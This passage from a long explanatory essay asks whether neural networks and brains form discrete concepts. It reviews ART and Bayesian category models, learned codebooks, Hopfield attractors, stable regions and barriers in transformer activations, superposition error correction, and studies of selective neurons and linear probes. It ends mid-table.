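The counting argument is sound, but a limit on the number of concepts can't by itself show that a model is unlike human learning, because every brain and every computer is finite. The limit is also tight only if each concept needs its own unit, since a hundred two-state units can form about 10³⁰ patterns. Smith and colleagues suggest that evolution may set the initial number of slots and that experience may then modify it, but they don't model how.

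Other models have no fixed limit on the number of categories. ART adds a category whenever no existing one passes the vigilance test. In a common type of Bayesian model, the next observation has a probability of α / (n + α) of starting a new category before the model uses its features, where n is the number of observations so far and α is a setting. With α = 1, this is 1 in 11 after ten observations and 1 in 1,001 after a thousand. The probability never reaches zero, so the model can always add another category.

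That answers the counting argument but not the broader complaint. Such a model can add a ninth animal, but it can't discover that laying eggs is a feature worth tracking, or that one variable causes another. I think the objection is strongest here. Smith and colleagues gave their agent size, colour and wings as features, just as Saxe and colleagues gave their network its list of properties. Smith and colleagues say themselves that a full account would have to explain how the features are learned.

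Adjusting numbers in a fixed structure can create a concept, so the complaint goes too far if it denies this. Elman's network had the same hidden units before and after training, but training made their activity distinguish nouns from verbs in a way that helped with prediction.

### Categorisation as part of the brain's predictions

In ART, the input selects a category and the stored expectation then checks the choice. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist Earl Miller propose that in the brain, the prediction comes first. Quanta Magazine's *A New Framework for How the Brain Compresses Our Noisy World* (August 2026) describes their proposal, in which the brain uses memories of similar situations and the current state of the body to prepare a response before the senses have identified anything. Categorisation would then happen throughout the nervous system. On the traditional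 view, it happens at the end of the process, when the brain matches features extracted from the senses to stored templates.

Suppose you feel a scratch on your leg. In a safe place you ignore it, but in tall grass on unfamiliar ground, with your heart already beating faster, you take it for a snake bite. Bayes' rule alone could explain the difference. If a twig and a snake are equally likely to produce that sensation, your interpretation depends only on what you already expected.

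Barrett and Miller go further and tie categories to the body's needs. A bruised apple is food to someone who is starving and a poor piece of fruit to someone who has just eaten. This example may show a change of category or only a change in what the person wants to do with the apple. Barrett counts it as a change of category because she defines a category as treating different things as equivalent in a particular situation, and she includes ways of acting on them.

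Barrett and Miller draw their evidence from existing anatomy and recordings. In the visual cortex, about 90% of synaptic connections support feedback, which could carry predictions toward the senses. The brain compresses incoming signals in stages as they travel to deeper regions. Miller's laboratory has also described waves of activity that carry information about goals and meet other waves carrying information from the senses. Barrett and Miller trace the predictions to the limbic core, a group of deep structures closely linked to regulating the body. Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist who was not part of the work, told Quanta Magazine that most of the literature places the source in the cortex instead. Barrett called the choice of any starting point arbitrary.

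The brain has ample feedback connections for sending predictions toward the senses, but their number does not establish that those predictions contain categories, or that categories form before the sensory signals have been processed. If Barrett and Miller are right, though, the test of identity may be too strict for brains, because a brain that assembles "apple" afresh each time, with different contents when the person is hungry, might not reuse any one unit for it.

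### Expectations that can turn out false

*What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) argues that a system must have expectations to represent anything. An image classifier that has only learned to respond to wrinkles might label a young face with painted wrinkles as "old". Its designers would call this a mistake, but the network has correctly detected wrinkles and has no expectation about age that could turn out false.

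Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake assumes that the object has properties she can't currently see, such as the ability to bite, and that it has them whether or not she is looking. If it never moves, she can discover her error. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya argue that a state represents something only if the system can, at least in principle, discover this kind of error.

For example, salt can be defined by patterns such as {tasting, salty} and {looking, white}. A pattern applies once half of its elements are present. The system infers salt if at least one pattern is complete, no applicable pattern is incomplete, and nothing unexpected occurs. Looking at white grains completes the second pattern, so the system infers salt. If it then tastes them and "salty" is missing, the first pattern applies but is incomplete, so the system drops the inference.

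The proposed circuit has one kind of error unit for expected features that are missing and another for unexpected features that are present. In ART 1, only unexpected features lower the match, which is why the input 1100 matched the prototype 1101 perfectly. Complement coding makes the network sensitive to both kinds of error.

By this standard, the slots in Smith and colleagues' model are probably just labels. The agent sees all three features at once, so "sturgeon" implies nothing about the animal that the agent hasn't already observed. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya give a similar example, in which an agent infers whether it is looking at a red ball or a green one. The inference may follow Bayes' rule, but it gives the agent no information beyond the colour it already sees.

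The paper's own small simulation distinguishes salt from sugar using patterns that were supplied rather than learned, so it shows that such a circuit can work but not that a network would learn one. It also builds in discreteness by requiring each pattern to be either mostly present or mostly absent.

### Learned codebooks

Vector quantisation builds in discreteness more directly. The network keeps a codebook of K learned vectors, c₁ to c_K, and replaces each activation z with the nearest one:

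k = the value of j that minimises ‖z − cⱼ‖

The designer decides that there will be K codes, and training determines what each code stands for. (Researchers can also fit a codebook to a finished network in order to analyse it, which is a different use.) The usual loss has two terms:

loss = ‖sg(z) − cₖ‖² + β‖z − sg(cₖ)‖²

Here sg is the stop-gradient described earlier. The first term moves the code toward the activation, and the second, scaled by β, moves the activation toward the code. Suppose the codes are 0 and 1 and the activation is 0.7, so the nearest code is 1. With β = 0.25 and a step size of 0.1, one update moves the code from 1 to 0.94 and the activation from 0.7 to 0.715.

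Such a layer passes the tests of boundaries and stability by construction. Activations of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same output, while 0.49 and 0.51 produce different ones. This would be true even if the activations were spread evenly with no gaps. The layer also has no vigilance test, so an activation of 50 gets the code 1 even if it is unlike anything the network has processed before.

A common problem is that many codes go unused. In the basic method, only the winning code moves. If the codes start at 0, 1 and 10 and all activations lie between 0 and 1, the third code never wins, so it never moves. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, found that when they used the basic method at the start of their model, most inputs were often assigned to a few codes. They got nearly all the codes into use by passing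 them through a small two-layer network with a non-linear function between the layers. Because the codes share the network's weights, an update for one code can move the others too.

### What codebooks contribute

Snapping to the nearest code can stop small errors from building up. Suppose the correct state is code 1 and each step of prediction adds an error of 0.1. After five steps, a continuous prediction may be off by 0.5. If the network snaps to the nearest whole number after every step, the error returns to zero each time. But if an error is larger than half the distance between codes, the network snaps to the wrong code.

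In *Discrete JEPA*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on simple image sequences. They started with I-JEPA, which learns by predicting its own activations for hidden parts of a picture, much as data2vec does for masked text. They added codes that summarise the whole picture, and kept continuous activations for its patches during training. They then trained a second network to predict the codes of future frames, and compared it with networks that predict I-JEPA's continuous activations.

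In one task, a single shape changed colour according to a repeating pattern. After seeing four frames, the version with codes predicted the colour perfectly for 200 steps, while the continuous versions got worse. In another task, four balls lit up in turn in different colours. The mean squared error of the predicted pictures, in hundredths, was:

| Steps ahead | With codes | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
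| 10 | 0.046 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.138 | 0.131 |
| 100 | 0.174 | 0.337 |
| 1,000 | 0.289 | 1.461 |

The continuous version was about 15 times as accurate at first, but about five times worse at the end. Discrete codes lose some detail immediately but preserve the rest. The correction of small errors seems enough to explain this result, though Baek and colleagues interpret it as a sign of deliberate planning. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of discrete codes, because the network that predicts codes trains with cross-entropy and the continuous ones train with squared error. Both artificial worlds consist of a few colours and objects, which suits a discrete code. The continuous version that kept every patch was initially better at predicting position.

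Liu and colleagues applied codebooks to language. Their model, ConceptLM, averages the activations of four successive tokens, predicts the next such average, and uses the prediction to help choose the next tokens. They compared it with ordinary language models and with ContextLM, which also predicts over groups of tokens but has no codebook. These are the average accuracies on nine standard tests, in per cent:

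| Model size | Ordinary | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.9 |
| 410 million parameters | 47.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 43.9 | 45.0 | 45.1 |

The largest model scores lower than the middle one because it comes from a different family and was trained on much less text. Most of the improvement appears without a codebook, which adds only 0.1 percentage points at the two larger sizes. Adding the method to an existing model with 8 billion parameters gave an average of 47.6 on four tests, compared with 47.5 for the same model after ordinary further training.

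ConceptLM is less discrete than its name suggests. It divides each averaged activation into segments and gives each segment its own codebook of 64 codes. With 12 segments, the "concept vocabulary" has 64¹² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹ possible combinations, enough to give each of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 its own combination.

The model also predicts each segment with a weighted sum of all 64 codes rather than picking one, and it is trained to make that sum match the continuous activation. If two codes lie at 0 and 1, for example, the model can predict 0.5. Liu and colleagues also keep the quantisation loss from affecting the rest of the network, so that loss doesn't pull the activations toward the codes. Their results therefore support predicting several tokens ahead, but they don't show whether a language model benefits from committing to one discrete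 concept at a time.

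## Activations that return to stable regions

A codebook corrects small errors because its designers added a step that replaces each activation with the nearest code. A network without a codebook can also correct errors if its ordinary processing carries nearby activations back to a few resting states. The classic example is the associative memory that John Hopfield described in 1982.

### A network that repairs a pattern

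A Hopfield network has one layer of units, each at +1 or −1, with a link between every pair. Suppose eight units have to store patterns A and B, and the network then receives a damaged copy of A:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Damaged A | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

Hebb's rule sets the link between units i and j to AᵢAⱼ + BᵢBⱼ. This is 2 if the units agree in both patterns, −2 if they differ in both, and 0 otherwise. The units then update one at a time. Each adds up the states of the others, weighted by the links, and takes the sign of the total.

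Unit 1 has non-zero links only to unit 2 (+2) and to units 7 and 8 (−2 each). In the damaged pattern, its input is 2 · 1 + (−2)(−1) + (−2)(−1) = 6, so the unit turns positive. The other units already have the same sign as their inputs, so the network settles at A.

This kind of resting state is called an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it form its basin. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* explains that the network evolves to minimise an energy. The energy is −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ is the state of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. During the repair, it falls from −12 to −24. Every flip lowers the energy, so the network eventually stops changing.

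If units 1 and 2 both have the wrong sign, the result depends on the order of updating. If unit 1 updates first, the network recovers A. If unit 7 updates first, it turns positive, and the network ends at the reverse of B, a pattern that was never stored. The starting pattern lies on the border between two basins.

A transformer has no such loop. It runs each layer once, every layer has its own weights, and nothing requires the activation to come to rest. But a stack of layers can still have a similar effect. Suppose each layer adds ½(x − x³) to a one-number activation x:

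| Start | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.22 | −0.33 | −0.47 |

Four layers move a starting value of 0.6 almost to 1, but move 0.1 only about halfway there. They nearly close the gap between 0.6 and 1.0, and widen the gap between 0.1 and −0.1 from 0.2 to 0.95.

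Evidence that a network returns activations to a stable region, or basin, has to show that displaced activations move toward the places where ordinary ones go. Low sensitivity to the displacement is not enough. If the output of the later layers depends only on the first of two coordinates, changing the second has no effect on the output, even though the layers have corrected nothing. A weaker sign of a basin is that the layers squeeze nearby activations together while stretching the space between groups.

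### Plateaus and borders in transformers

In an early test on the small version of GPT-2, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Interim research report*) rotated an activation from real text toward random directions. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. There was no such plateau when they started from random points.

Part of that flatness may come from the measure, the KL divergence between two sets of output probabilities. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even for changes made after the last layer, where no layer remains to correct them. The distance between late activations is a safer measure.

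Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used that distance. They took two prompts with activations A and B after the first layer, and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. For prompts ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly even rate. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that mist and dust share a region. However, they divided each curve by its final value, so a straight line shows that the change was even, and not that it was small.

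Another test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. In networks with random weights, the curves were close to straight, so architecture alone doesn't produce the regions. The curves became steeper in the middle as training went on, and were steeper in larger models. In two-dimensional slices through the activation space, the outputs blended smoothly at first, then formed patches with sharp borders during training.

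In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter and the borders sharper with each additional layer between the change and the measurement, as in the four-layer example. Besides attention, each transformer layer contains a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim held the feedforward outputs at their average over all the steps from A to B, but doing the same to attention made little difference.

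They also observed that the intermediate activations moved toward the two original ones as they passed through the layers. This comes closer to evidence for basins than a flat curve does. But their measure compares an activation's distance to A with its distance to B, so an activation could score as close to A while remaining far from both.

### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues' experiments come with better controls. For an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, Finlayson and colleagues followed a circle:

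γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length 1. Moving along the circle changes the activation's direction but not its length. They sent points on the circle through a block of layers and measured the speed, meaning how far the output moves for a small change in θ. They also measured how much the activation's length grew.

They compared natural activations, which came from ordinary documents, with two kinds of synthetic ones. They made shuffled activations by taking each coordinate from a different natural activation. They drew Gaussian activations at random from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as the natural ones. Both controls match simple statistics of natural activations but lack the combinations that text produces.

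Natural and synthetic activations both lay in slow stretches of the circle, so the speed at a single activation did not distinguish them, and low sensitivity is not unique to activations that text produces. But on circles drawn through two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak and fell again between them, a pattern the team calls a velocity barrier. Pairs of synthetic activations generally shared one slow stretch.

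The team then tried to tell 128 new natural pairs from synthetic ones by the height of the barrier alone. They scored the result by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random synthetic pair, with 0.5 for guessing:

| Model | Natural or Gaussian | Natural or shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.963 | 0.980 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.984 | 0.996 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 0.986 |

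The barriers build up over several layers. The speed profile of a single layer showed no significant difference between natural and synthetic activations.

A barrier shows that the layers stretch the space between two natural activations, but not that a displaced activation returns. Measurements of activation length give more direct evidence about whether it does. Natural activations generally grew moderately in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. Synthetic activations inserted at one layer gradually approached the natural growth rate in later layers. We would expect this if they were moving into the regions that text occupies, but activations in quite different regions can grow at the same rate. Length was also an inconsistent indicator across layers, with an AUROC for Gaussian controls in Qwen of 0.965 at layer 26 and 0.478 at layer 36.

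### Steering from one basin to another

If basins affect what a model does, steering should work best when it moves an activation well into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, using the difference between the average activations for Wikipedia pages in the two languages.

Along this direction the speed profile usually had two low points with a barrier between them. Activations on one side led to English output, and those on the other to Chinese. The team's adaptive method chooses the steering strength separately for each activation, so that it lands at the low point of the neighbouring basin. They compared it with a fixed strength and with the best strength for each case, which they found by trying different strengths. The table gives the percentage of most probable next tokens in each script (the rest, such as punctuation,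 belong to neither group):

| Steering strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best for each case | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Most of the improvement over the untuned method comes from choosing a better fixed strength. Aiming for the low point adds another 1.0 percentage point of Chinese output on Wikipedia and 3.1 points on other web text. This modest gain shows that the speed profile contains usable information about where the output will change.

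In another test, the team steered only the first token's activations in a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations for later tokens also tended to fall in that basin. Later tokens can use information from the first one through attention, so the persistence may not come from the basin itself.

### Why crowded features need error correction

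*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why a network might need to correct its activations. Suppose the inputs have many yes-or-no features, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the features present. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

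The network can read a feature by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. Every other active feature adds some interference. If 20 other features are active and each overlaps with the direction of an absent feature by 0.05, the reading for the absent feature is 20 × 0.05 = 1, as if it were present. Overlaps of opposite sign usually cancel part of this interference.

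The errors can grow when the network computes with these readings. One way to compute "both features are present" from readings a and b is

max(0, a + b − 1)

If each reading can be off by ε, the result of one step can be off by 2ε, and the result of n steps by 2ⁿε. With ε = 0.05, the error can reach 0.8 after four steps. After each step, a correction that sets readings below 0.25 to 0 and those above 0.75 to 1 would remove the error.

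Hänni and colleagues construct correction layers that let a deep network of width d compute a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000. Their construction assumes that only a few features are active at once. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them in a language model.

Under the theory, the correction has to suppress interference, which is spread thinly over many features, while letting real features through. This leads to the testable prediction that a push along one feature's direction should have more effect than an equally long push divided between two features.

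### The superellipse test

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They built 33 concept directions from differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The concepts included wealth, verb tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. For 318 pairs of directions with little overlap, they rotated early activations toward each direction and toward mixtures of the two. They recorded the angle at which a late activation changed by more than a set threshold.

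Let α₁ and α₂ be these angles for the two pure directions, and α the angle for a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ. The researchers fitted the results with a curve called a superellipse:

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the two terms in brackets trace a circle, and only the total size of the push matters after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. As p increases, the circle bulges toward a square, in which each direction has its own independent threshold.

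This exponent matters because a response with p = 2 has at most as many special axes as the space has dimensions, while superposition requires more. With p = 2, the pushes in a plane that have equal effect form an ellipse, which has only one most sensitive axis. The response therefore could not be more sensitive along each of three feature directions in that plane than along the directions between them.

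For two equally sensitive directions in an equal mixture, cos φ and sin φ are both 1/√2. If r is sin α divided by sin α₁, the equation becomes

2 · (r/√2)ᵖ = 1, so r = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2.3, r is about 1.046, so the mixture needs a push about 5% larger. If each pure direction reaches the threshold at 30 degrees, the mixture reaches it at about 31.5 degrees. These are the exponents for Gemma-2-9B, with the extra push they would imply for an equal mixture:

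| Directions | Median p | Extra push |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from matched prompts | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Directions chosen for their large effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences between random activations | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Main axes of variation | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The differences between random activations are the most informative control because they come from real text and lack only the shared concept. The result for concepts also held in five other models, and the average exponent for concept directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and many changes to the method.

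The effect is consistent but small. Fully independent thresholds would require a 41% larger push for the mixture. The effect may be small because the concept directions only approximate the features the network uses. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when the researchers tilted those directions by about 37 degrees. They place little weight on the exact values, since the toy network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

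A high exponent p is not enough to identify a concept. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Concepts, tokens or whole contexts?

The few examples here fit best with regions that group contexts by what is likely to come next, much as the merging argument for prediction would suggest. The regions don't correspond one to one with tokens, since the sentences ending in "mist" and "dust" had no clear border between them. They don't simply follow similarity of meaning either. Janiak and colleagues found a sharp border between two versions of a sentence about picking up the phone, one ending in "to call her" and the other in "to call him". "Her" and "him" are close in meaning, but the model's most probable next token was "mom" after the first and a full stop after the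 second.

Giglemiani and colleagues also found evidence that whole activations matter. They built synthetic activations for GPT-2 by adding up directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of candidate features. Some of these matched real activations in how common their features were and in the angles between those features, but they still had less pronounced plateaus. If each feature had its own plateau, any combination of common features should have been about as stable as a real activation.

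Some basins match broad categories. Finlayson and colleagues examined activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia pages in a plane that contrasts the three languages. Each language's activations fell into their own basin, which covered different tokens and contexts, and the English basin was the largest. Random pairs of activations also had barriers between them, so one activation can belong to a broad region along one direction and a narrow one along another. The basins researchers find therefore depend on the directions they examine, and don't provide a single list of the network's concepts.

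Most of the natural pairs probably differed in both token and context, so we can't tell from their barriers which difference mattered. Finlayson and colleagues expect the same token in slightly different contexts to be a more complicated case, where the activations may lie along a continuous surface. No one has tested such pairs, so we don't know whether activations vary gradually with small differences in context or also fall into separate basins.

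### What causes the stable regions

The feedforward blocks produce the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, but this doesn't explain why training shapes the blocks that way. One possible explanation is error correction for superposition. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report objected that a network without superposition could produce similar results if it worked correctly and represented its features as directions. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary. The report also found that outputs are especially sensitive to pushes toward other real activations. Heimersheim later became less confident in this finding because follow-up work suggested that the choice of baseline could explain much of it.

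The newer result for mixtures is more specific, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider other explanations. Networks may learn to be robust to small changes in general. Alternatively, natural activations may lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and the layers may move activations back toward it without correcting individual features.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's account of image classifiers suggests another cause. Next-token prediction is also a classification task, so training may stretch activation space where the most probable token changes and compress it elsewhere. This would explain why the borders sharpen with training and why "her" and "him" fall on different sides of a border. It is less clear that this stretching would make a mixture of two concepts harder to detect than either concept alone.

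A more direct kind of correction, in which each layer partly cancels what the previous one added, doesn't seem to cause stable regions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports this cancellation in five of seven model families. The cosine between consecutive layers' contributions averages about −0.2, and the effect develops during training. But it is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, both of which have stable regions. Gemma models show the cancellation, but Janiak and colleagues reported Gemma as an exception to their results on stable regions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, and it isn't clear whether the model version or the method explains the difference.

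One could test the superposition explanation directly by training otherwise similar language models on data with different numbers of features, then checking whether plateaus and exponents increase as features become more crowded. In the toy network, the exponent p rose with the number of features per neuron.

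## Evidence from single neurons, probes and clustering

To find a stable region, researchers have to disturb a network and observe how its later layers respond. Recording activations for many inputs and comparing them with categories is easier, and researchers have done it for much longer. They look for neurons that respond to one category, train probes on whole activations, or use an algorithm to cluster the activations.

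### Neurons that separate one class from the rest

On the strictest measure, a neuron is selective for class A only if its activations for A don't overlap with its activations for anything else. For a neuron that is more active for A, the measure is

gap = lowest activation for A − highest activation for any other class

If the gap is positive, a single threshold on this neuron picks out the class without error, so the neuron is a localist code like the central unit for bleggs. For example, if a neuron's activation is between 0.7 and 0.9 for cats and peaks at 0.6 for everything else, the gap is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If one dog reaches 0.75, the gap becomes −0.05 and the neuron no longer counts as a localist code, however well it separates cats from the other animals.

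Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, looked for such neurons in small networks with one hidden layer. Each network typically sorted 500 strings of 500 bits into ten classes. Members of a class shared a block of 50 ones, and their other bits were random. Usually 0 to 10% of the hidden neurons had a positive gap for some class. These neurons were more common when each class had fewer examples, and they disappeared when the researchers randomly deleted about 40% of the ones in the shared block.

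Adding noise during training through dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each step, had the opposite effect. The networks had 18 selective neurons on average without dropout and 74 with 90% dropout. The team suggests that duplicate local codes protect against the loss of neurons. With 20% dropout, a class represented by a single neuron loses all its information in a fifth of the training steps and none in the rest, whereas a distributed code loses a fifth of its information at every step.

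In most of these runs, the correct output for a class was a pattern over 50 output units. When each class had its own output unit instead, very few selective neurons emerged in the hidden layer. Discrete labels therefore don't automatically produce matching hidden neurons. This is compatible with neural collapse, because activations can gather at one point per class while every neuron is active for several classes.

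### A butterfly detector that misses butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with a thousand classes. They recorded about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers while it processed 721,536 pictures that it classified correctly. No unit had a positive gap for any class. Other researchers had nevertheless described units in such networks as object detectors, on the strength of more lenient measures:

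precision = share of the 60 most activating pictures that belong to one class

class selectivity = (average for the class − average for the rest) / (sum of the two averages)

In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units examined scored above 0.9 on class selectivity, but only 14 scored above 0.9 on precision. A high class selectivity score is easy to get because the measure uses only averages. Suppose a unit's activation is 20 for half the pictures in a class and 0 for the other half, while it is 10 for 5% of all other pictures and 0 for the rest. The averages are 10 and 0.5, so the score is (10 − 0.5) / (10 + 0.5) ≈ 0.90, even though the unit doesn't respond to half the class.

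One unit had a precision of 0.98 because 59 of the 60 pictures that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. These were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, though even a perfect detector could fit only 60 into its top 60. But at the lower threshold that best balances misses against false alarms, over 99% of the pictures above the threshold showed something else, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

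This is partly because monarchs are rare among the pictures. If a threshold admitted every monarch and only 10% of the other pictures, it would still admit about 58 wrong pictures for each monarch. The unit carries information about butterflies, but the network can't identify them from this unit alone.

Networks sometimes learn perfectly selective units. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work by Bowers and others on recurrent networks that had to hold several words in memory at once. Some units in these networks responded only to a single letter or word. When the same kind of network learned words one at a time, no such units appeared. The sum of distributed patterns for several words may fit more than one set of words, and separate units avoid this ambiguity. AlexNet only has to name one object per picture, which could explain why it differs from these networks, but it is also far larger,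 so size could explain the difference too.

### Neurons that recur across models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two language models and correlated each neuron's activations in one with those of every neuron in the other. They kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match, and called the neurons in these pairs Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks produced hardly any matches.

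The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as N^0.5 to N^0.7, where N is the total number of neurons, in language models with 100 million to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of what it was. Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while other neurons did not.

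The team explains both trends by competition for neurons. Rank the features of the data by importance, with r = 1 for the most important, and let the importance fall as r^(−β) with β above 1. If a network divides a limited budget so as to reduce its loss the most, the degree to which one neuron isolates feature r is

s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

The cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β). Suppose β = 2 and r₀ = 20. The tenth feature then has a score of 3, and the thirtieth has a score of 0. In a network about four times as large, r₀ is 40, and these scores rise to 15 and 0.78. A larger network isolates its important features more cleanly and starts to isolate some rarer ones, but most of the additional features still share neurons.

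Dravid and colleagues tested a Rosetta neuron that responded to JavaScript in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They used its activation to select text from a collection of code in several programming languages, taking as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection. The selection had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means it contained all the JavaScript and nothing else. Another JavaScript neuron, which had no match in the other model, scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. The Rosetta neuron comes much closer to a real detector than the butterfly unit did, though it is a single, hand-picked case. The general trend in language models may partly concern words rather than concepts, because selectivity was measured by how strongly a neuron's output favours a few tokens.

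### What happens without the selective neurons

A neuron can respond to a category without contributing to the network's output. To test whether it contributes, researchers ablate (disable) the neuron, usually by setting its output to zero, and measure what changes.

Two results from 2018 seemed to conflict, but both can be true. As Gale and colleagues report, Morcos and others found that units with high class selectivity were not especially important to their networks' performance, while Zhou and others found that removing the most selective units hurt performance on the corresponding categories more than on others. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class out of a thousand by 20 percentage points, average accuracy falls by only 0.02 points.

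More recent work confirms that disabling neurons can have targeted effects. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that disabling neurons specific to certain classes, such as 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz, affected classification more than disabling random ones. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined neurons selective for the doer of an action, such as "dog" in "the dog chased the cat". Disabling them lowered accuracy on that role by 2.9% in the smallest model but raised it by 14.4% in the largest. In the larger models, these neurons apparently interfered with identifying the role. The figures come from one training run per model, although the general pattern also appeared in repeated runs on GPT-2 and another model family.

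Which neurons count as selective also depends on how researchers choose them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by its estimated effect on the loss. Disabling the top Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested. The corresponding effect for the top English neurons was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of the models, but the results changed under a different ranking method. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that 93.3% of the neurons it linked to Chinese also served other languages, most often Japanese. A neuron shared by Chinese and Japanese would look specific to Chinese in a comparison that includes only Chinese and English.

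Some behaviours depend on a small group of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) traces the plural ending "-s" to nine neurons across seven layers, so a search for a single plural neuron would miss most of them.

### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe can find a category that is spread over many neurons. Researchers collect activations h for inputs that people have labeled, keep the network fixed, and train weights w and a number b so that

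p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for members of the category and close to 0 for everything else. They then test the probe on new inputs.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a version of probing in which the user defines a concept by a set of examples and a set of random counterexamples. The probe's weight vector w gives the concept's direction, and researchers can check how closely it aligns with the direction for one of the network's output classes. Räz objects that examples never fix a single concept. A network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane, and pictures of planes can't distinguish the two, though synthetic pictures that show one without the other would help.

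Even a probe for exactly the right concept can succeed where there is no gap, as with the earlier even spread from −1 to 1. It can also make a continuum look sharply divided. Suppose a network represents temperature by one number h, equal to the temperature in degrees, and the inputs are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39. Somebody labels everything above 20 as "warm". Here are the outputs of two probes, one with w = 0.1 and one with w = 5, both with their threshold at 20:

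| Temperature | w = 0.1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
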